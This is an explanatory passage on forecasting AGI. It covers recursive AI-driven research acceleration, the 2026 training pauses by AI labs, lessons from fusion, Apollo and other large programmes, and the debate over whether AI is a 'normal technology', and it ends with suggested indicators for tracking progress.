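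One analysis measures AI capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. It estimates from past models that a 15% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about one point. It also assumes that 15% more research eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. So if a one-point improvement in AI makes research 15% more productive, it leads to another one-point improvement. If the productivity gain is more than 15%, each improvement leads to a bigger one. If it is less, each improvement still leads to another, but they get smaller.

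Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per index point. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that its models made them about four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when the productivity benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain. If the true gain is twofold, at the upper end of a METR survey of technical workers, the figure is only about 4% per point.

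The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as the highest estimate implies, while research effort only triples, the same reasoning lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. That calculation is not in the paper, and research effort may also have grown faster than assumed there. "Not yet" is a reasonable reading of the data, but other plausible assumptions could overturn it.

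The loop also seems to be getting stronger. In an Anthropic comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Both companies have an interest in reporting impressive figures. Still, an average over 18 months would hide a recent increase.

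Cunningham and colleagues also explain why an acceleration might not last. AI may improve only the parts of research where a computer can check the result. If training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one free, the total cost only halves. Further progress then depends on the process that AI can't yet improve. AI might also become extremely good at making algorithms efficient but improve slowly at other work, in which case it would not amount to AGI.

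*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between an improvement in AI and its benefit to researchers, because somebody must first train, test and deploy the better model. A strong loop with a year's delay would raise the pace much more slowly than one with a month's delay.

If the loop becomes self-sustaining, the "much later" part of the "soon or much later" argument no longer holds, because progress could accelerate even after growth in compute had slowed. Forecasters would then learn more from how much research AI can do than from the size of AI budgets.

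### Choosing to slow down

AI developers have so far mostly tried to remove obstacles to faster progress, but in 2026 some also paused some of their training. After safety incidents involving its AI agents, OpenAI paused one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

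OpenAI went further in September, when it announced that it was pausing all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. But it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so its customers waited only weeks.

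When a company pauses the training that turns money into better models, it still pays for its chips, buildings and staff, so its spending would look unchanged. It can use the idle chips for safety research or to serve customers, and the revenue from customers may pay for faster growth later.

The pauses of 2026 were too short to affect any forecast much. In the illustration above, losing two weeks of fivefold growth lowers the chance of AGI that year from 7.1% to 6.8%. The pauses matter more as evidence that companies will sometimes stop. In the argument from investment, a ban or a war is an outside interruption. A pause for safety, however, becomes more likely as AI improves, because a mistake can cause more damage when the system is more capable.

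Competition discourages pausing. A developer that stops for three months while its rivals' compute grows fivefold a year falls behind by a factor of about 1.5. According to Semafor, Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said in February 2026 that it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps to get around the problem: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The second step would slow progress the most, but no company can take it alone. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide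 slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

Governments have been more willing to ask for precautions than to limit the pace of AI development. President Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI. New York's law on the largest models takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. None of these measures limits how much compute a company may use.

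Local opposition has stopped more construction. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion, about what the four largest spenders plan to spend in six weeks of 2026.

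## What separates programmes that delivered from those that did not

Most of the many explanations for why these programmes succeeded or failed fit at least one famous case. The table below compares the programmes on five features. Money counts as sustained if the main funders kept paying for about as long as the planners had asked. A trial is one attempt that shows developers whether an approach works.

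| Programme | Was the money sustained? | Was the governing science known? | Length of one trial | Do partial results earn money? | Does the technical measure track the goal? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | No, for American tokamaks | Yes | Decades for the largest machines | No | Partly | Stalled and late |
| Fifth Generation | Yes | No | Years | Hardly | No | Met its speed target, missed its goal |
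| Strategic Computing | Mostly | No | Months | Some | Poorly, except in speech | Missed its main goals |
| Self-driving cars | By a few companies | No | Days to find faults, years to prove safety | Little while a driver is needed | Well for taxis, poorly for driving anywhere | Late, and within limits |
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Mostly | Months to years | No | Yes | Delivered |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Minutes for an engine test | No | Yes | Delivered |
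| Genome project | Yes | Yes | Days | No | Yes | Delivered early |
| War on Cancer | Yes | No | Years | Yes | Disputed | No general cure, but fewer deaths |
| Solar panels | Yes, by buyers and subsidies | Yes | Weeks to months | Yes | Yes | Cheap and widespread |
| Fission | Yes, in France | Yes | 5 to 17 years for a plant | Yes, once a plant runs | Yes | Widespread, but no cheaper |
| Current AI | So far | No | Days to months | Yes | Disputed | Rapid progress, no AGI yet |

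Several entries are judgement calls, and with only ten finished or long-running cases, a feature could match the outcomes by chance. Suppose the bomb, Apollo, the genome project and solar panels count as successes and the other six as failures. A meaningless feature, assigned by coin toss, would match at least eight of the ten outcomes about 5% of the time. With five such features, the chance that at least one would match that many is about one in four.

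### Testing the explanations

Sustained funding looks close to necessary, since no programme in the table reached its goal after its main funders had left. It isn't sufficient, because the Fifth Generation and the War on Cancer had it and still missed their goals. Success can also sustain funding, since funders tend to keep paying for work that is going well. Machine translation is an exception if the question is whether a technology arrives rather than whether a particular programme succeeds. American agencies stopped funding it in the 1960s, and it arrived decades later using methods and text that others had paid for.

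Known science helped the bomb, Apollo and genome teams, but it did not keep fusion on schedule. Physicists have known since 1955 what conditions a reactor needs, yet for twelve years the fuel at NIF, the Californian fusion laser, behaved in ways its designers did not expect. French reactors got more expensive even though their builders understood fission. By contrast, AI has advanced without an agreed theory of intelligence. Known science probably helps mainly by letting developers calculate how far they still have to go, which Apollo's engineers could do and AI researchers can't.

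Short trials gave Apollo's engineers and solar manufacturers many chances to correct mistakes. The Manhattan Project managed without short trials by building several kinds of plant at once, which was expensive but saved years. Strategic Computing's land vehicle had frequent trials, but the contractor learned mainly how to pass the next one. Quick feedback helps only if passing the trial brings developers closer to the goal.

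Solar panels and computer chips kept improving for decades because sales of intermediate versions sustained the work. The atomic bomb, Apollo and the genome project produced nothing to sell along the way, but governments were willing to fund them until they were finished. A programme seems to need either sales or that kind of government commitment, and American magnetic fusion had neither once oil prices fell.

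Of the five features, having a measure that tracks the goal fits the outcomes best. The amount of bomb-grade uranium, the letters of DNA read and the price of a solar panel were all close to what the funders wanted, while logical inferences per second were not. Fission is the clearest exception, because cost per kilowatt was a good measure but mostly rose. This assessment may benefit from hindsight. The Fifth Generation's planners believed in 1982 that faster inference would lead to machines that could converse, so a table written that year might have had "yes" in that column.

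### Where AI differs most from fusion

AI developers can test a small change within days and train a large model in months, whereas ITER will have taken decades to build. Suppose a technology has five hidden obstacles, and its developers find each one only by running into it. They would get past all five in 20 months if each attempt took four months, but would need 75 years if each took 15 years.

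There is some support for this within fusion. NIF's physicists could change the fuel pellet or the laser pulse and fire again without building another machine, and their gain rose about 400-fold between 2013 and 2025. The tokamak record for gain did not improve over the same period.

AI's advantage may shrink at the largest scale, because the biggest data centres take years to build. If progress comes to depend on a new site for each attempt, AI research will look a little more like fusion research, although developers can still run thousands of smaller experiments while each site is being built.

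AI's other large advantage is that customers buy partly capable systems. A chatbot that makes mistakes can still save a programmer an hour, whereas a reactor that returns 60% of its heating energy produces no net power to sell. Fusion therefore needed funders who would believe in the final goal for decades, while AI companies can sell to customers who don't believe in AGI.

That makes AI funding sturdier, but customers may also pull developers away from AGI. A company may work on making its current model more convenient instead of looking for a new method if that earns more. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, described GPT-5 as an example of developers shifting their emphasis from models to products. The large training runs of 2026 suggest that the shift was far from complete.

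### Where AI resembles fusion

In both fields, a technical measure can improve while the goal seems to get no closer. The best triple product achieved in a tokamak rose about 190-fold between 1976 and 1991. Over roughly the same period, the date American officials gave for a demonstration plant moved from the late 1990s to 2025.

AI systems now score near the maximum on many tests, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that agents, which carry out tasks on their own, still failed about one attempt in three. These results are compatible because a mathematics test covers a small part of what an employee does, so a perfect score can leave most of the abilities needed for AGI untested.

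People in both fields have also changed what counts as success. In fusion, NIF reached "breakeven" only by a definition that leaves out most of the electricity its lasers use. In AI, the economist Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's o3 model AGI in 2025, although it could not have replaced most office workers. Sceptics change the standard too, by treating each ability as unimportant once a machine has it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the idea of AGI is so imprecise that people may not be able to tell, even afterwards, whether somebody has built it. If so, it may never be clear whether a forecast of "AGI by 2035" was right.

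### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that electricity is a much better comparison for AI than fusion. By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI gradually and keep a good deal of control over its effects. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

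*AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages, which Narayanan illustrates with programming in a slide presentation of the same name. The method is the language model, and the product is a code editor built on it. Early adoption comes when individuals make simple apps with such tools, and adaptation comes when software becomes extremely personalised. Each stage takes time, so a better model doesn't immediately change the economy.

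This claim is mainly about use. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had brought them supporters. They also think technical progress is easier to predict than its consequences. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 described what AI might look like in 2026. He was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he has acknowledged.

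*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious ones. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic program, but in one study the reply cites, 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

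The adoption figures can support either side because they measure different things. Generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI. But in August 2024, when 40% of American adults had used it, it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The share of working hours matters more for the economy because it shows how much work depends on the tool, rather than how quickly people try it. That figure is now more than two years old.

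The two sides also disagree about why self-driving cars took so long. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the danger of learning on real roads, which limited how quickly companies could expand each round of testing. AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the real problem is that AI needs too much data, which better methods could fix. This is a good answer about how cars learn, but it is weaker on how companies can show that they are safe. An examiner can pass a teenager after a short test because society has long experience of human drivers. A new kind of driver, however quickly it learned, would still have to cover millions of miles to show that its serious mistakes are rare.

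The deepest disagreement is about AI that improves itself. AI Futures Project expected this to begin within two to ten years of its 2025 reply, inside companies that adopt their own tools quickly and face little regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as slow institutions. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the normal technology framework holds unless something such as recursive self-improvement causes a discontinuity. He still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and he told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that he expected the transformation to take decades.

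Evidence on AI's ability to do research remains mixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues, reports two case studies from 2026 that used questions from unpublished papers. Agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, describe the studies as early evidence that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that choosing good experiments and judging the results may be harder to automate than running them.

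AGI could arrive soon and still spread slowly, so none of this refutes the argument from investment. But if many jobs depend on knowledge that a system can gain only by working inside an organisation, slow adoption would also delay AGI itself. AGI must be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, and a system that still needs years of such experience does not yet meet that standard.

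### Is something missing that money does not buy?

A different objection is that current methods can't produce AGI at any scale companies can afford. In late 2025, some sceptics put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand.

The sceptics' main evidence was that AI learns slowly. By their count, AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, needed about 60,000 years of practice games to reach the top league. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had only 23 years of practice, so the program needed more than 2,500 times as much. Companies can supply that much practice in a game, but not in psychotherapy or private business negotiations, which leave few records, or in work that keeps changing.

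On this view, AGI needs a new method, and new methods take a long time to mature. Training neural networks by backpropagation, which traces each error back through the network to correct it, dates from about 1970 but took about 41 years to become dominant in image recognition. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher with his own plan for reaching human-level AI, said in 2024 that getting there would take at least a decade and probably much more.

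Critics of the one-in-a-thousand figure point out that language models went from an obscure idea in 2018 to passing professional exams within about seven years. A new method would also start with far more chips, software and trained engineers than language models had. The right method may already exist in some little-known paper. Neither seven years nor 41 is a reliable guide, because a forecaster can choose which year to count from. But if nobody can predict when a discovery will come, that is a reason to avoid a probability close to zero.

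Some of the sceptics' evidence is also out of date. They argued that a thorough test of machine intelligence should include the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which the best AI systems then scored under 30%. The best score is now 96%. They also wrote that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any scientific field, but in 2026 these models answered open questions in mathematics.

Suppose a sceptic was 99% sure that current methods lacked something essential. She gave AI a 10% chance of answering open mathematical questions by 2026 if she was right, and an 80% chance if she was wrong. Seeing AI do so by then should lower her confidence to about 93%. She can reasonably keep her opinion, but she should now think it is about seven times as likely as before that nothing essential is missing.

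The point about learning has held up better. AI systems still struggle to improve with practice the way a new employee does, and their success in mathematics doesn't show that they can learn an unfamiliar job from a few examples.

Sceptics also have a good objection to step 4 of the argument from investment, the claim that somebody tries each promising approach. Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, has said that fundamental AI research is hard to fund. In a passage that AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI researchers have tended to crowd around popular ideas and neglected neural networks for decades. A tenfold rise in spending may therefore mostly buy larger versions of the same experiment. Still, an idea that is cheap to test needs only one patient backer, and somebody kept working on neural networks through those decades.

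### Technologies held back by choice

Investment can also fail because people decide not to build something. Katja Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists examples including human cloning, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and vaccines against strep A bacteria. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about half a million people a year. AI Impacts, a research group Grace co-founded, has since studied other technologies that people had strong incentives to pursue but resisted, such as vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

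These cases show that profit or public benefit doesn't make a technology inevitable. They are less useful for estimating how often restraint works, because researchers looked for examples of it. It is also easy to confuse restraint with other causes of delay. Electric cars, for instance, were held back for decades partly because batteries were poor. Restraint is often temporary, too. Biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms in 1974, then resumed them under safety rules.

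Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of international restraint, though several countries built them anyway. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in May 2026 that controls worked as well as they did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. They think AI has no such physical bottleneck, because its main techniques are well known and rivals can match the leading models within months. That claim is probably too strong for the largest training runs, which need huge amounts of electricity and chips that only a few companies can make. It is much more convincing for existing models, because anyone who obtains a copy can run it on far less hardware than was needed to train it.

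A lasting ban would undermine the claim that AGI must eventually arrive. If the chance of success is *p* each year and the chance of a permanent halt is *q*, and the two can't happen in the same year, the chance that success comes first is *p*/(*p* + *q*). If those chances are 5% and 1%, AGI has an 83% chance of eventually arriving. If the chance of success is only 1% each year, that falls to 50%, because AGI is likely to take longer and people have more opportunities to stop it.

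### What a forecaster should do

A forecaster should predict input, performance, the goal and use separately, because success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. The forecaster should also attach conditions to each date. In 1976, American fusion planners gave a different date for each budget, but people later quoted the dates without the budgets. An AI forecaster could likewise give one date if compute keeps growing fivefold a year and another if growth slows.

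Forecasts of when a technology will arrive need much wider ranges than forecasts of the direction of progress. Suppose a forecaster can't decide whether the yearly chance of AGI is 10% or 1%, and considers the two equally likely. The chance that AGI has arrived then reaches 10% within about two years, passes 50% after 18 years, and reaches 90% after about 160 years.

Predictions about how people will use a technology deserve the least confidence. Import AI (2026) reports law professor Matthew Tokson's warning that people have a very poor record of predicting technology. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast suggests that even someone who correctly predicts what the machines will be like may misjudge their effects.

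It also helps to say beforehand what would change one's mind. Narayanan gives good examples in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He said it would count against his view if skills learned in games or simulations transferred well to messy real tasks. He would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. He would also change his views substantially if AI companies let their systems run teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money.

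The thresholds in the next table are only illustrations, but a forecaster could write down something similar today.

| | What to measure | What would count against a forecast of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Compute used by the leading developers | It grows less than twofold a year for two years |
| Performance | Best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index | It rises by less than 10 points in two years, compared with 28 at the recent pace |
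| Goal | Success in fifty kinds of remote job, chosen in advance, at no more than a human's cost | No system can do them all for three months by the forecast date |
| Use | Working hours that involve AI, and what firms produce | Hours rise steeply, but output barely changes |

Waiting a full decade to declare a stall would make the warning nearly useless. The triple product of tokamaks doubled about every twenty months until 1995, so by 2000 three expected doublings had not happened. A forecaster who also tracked input would have known that nobody was close to finishing a larger machine, and could have predicted a later date for fusion power years before the decade was up.
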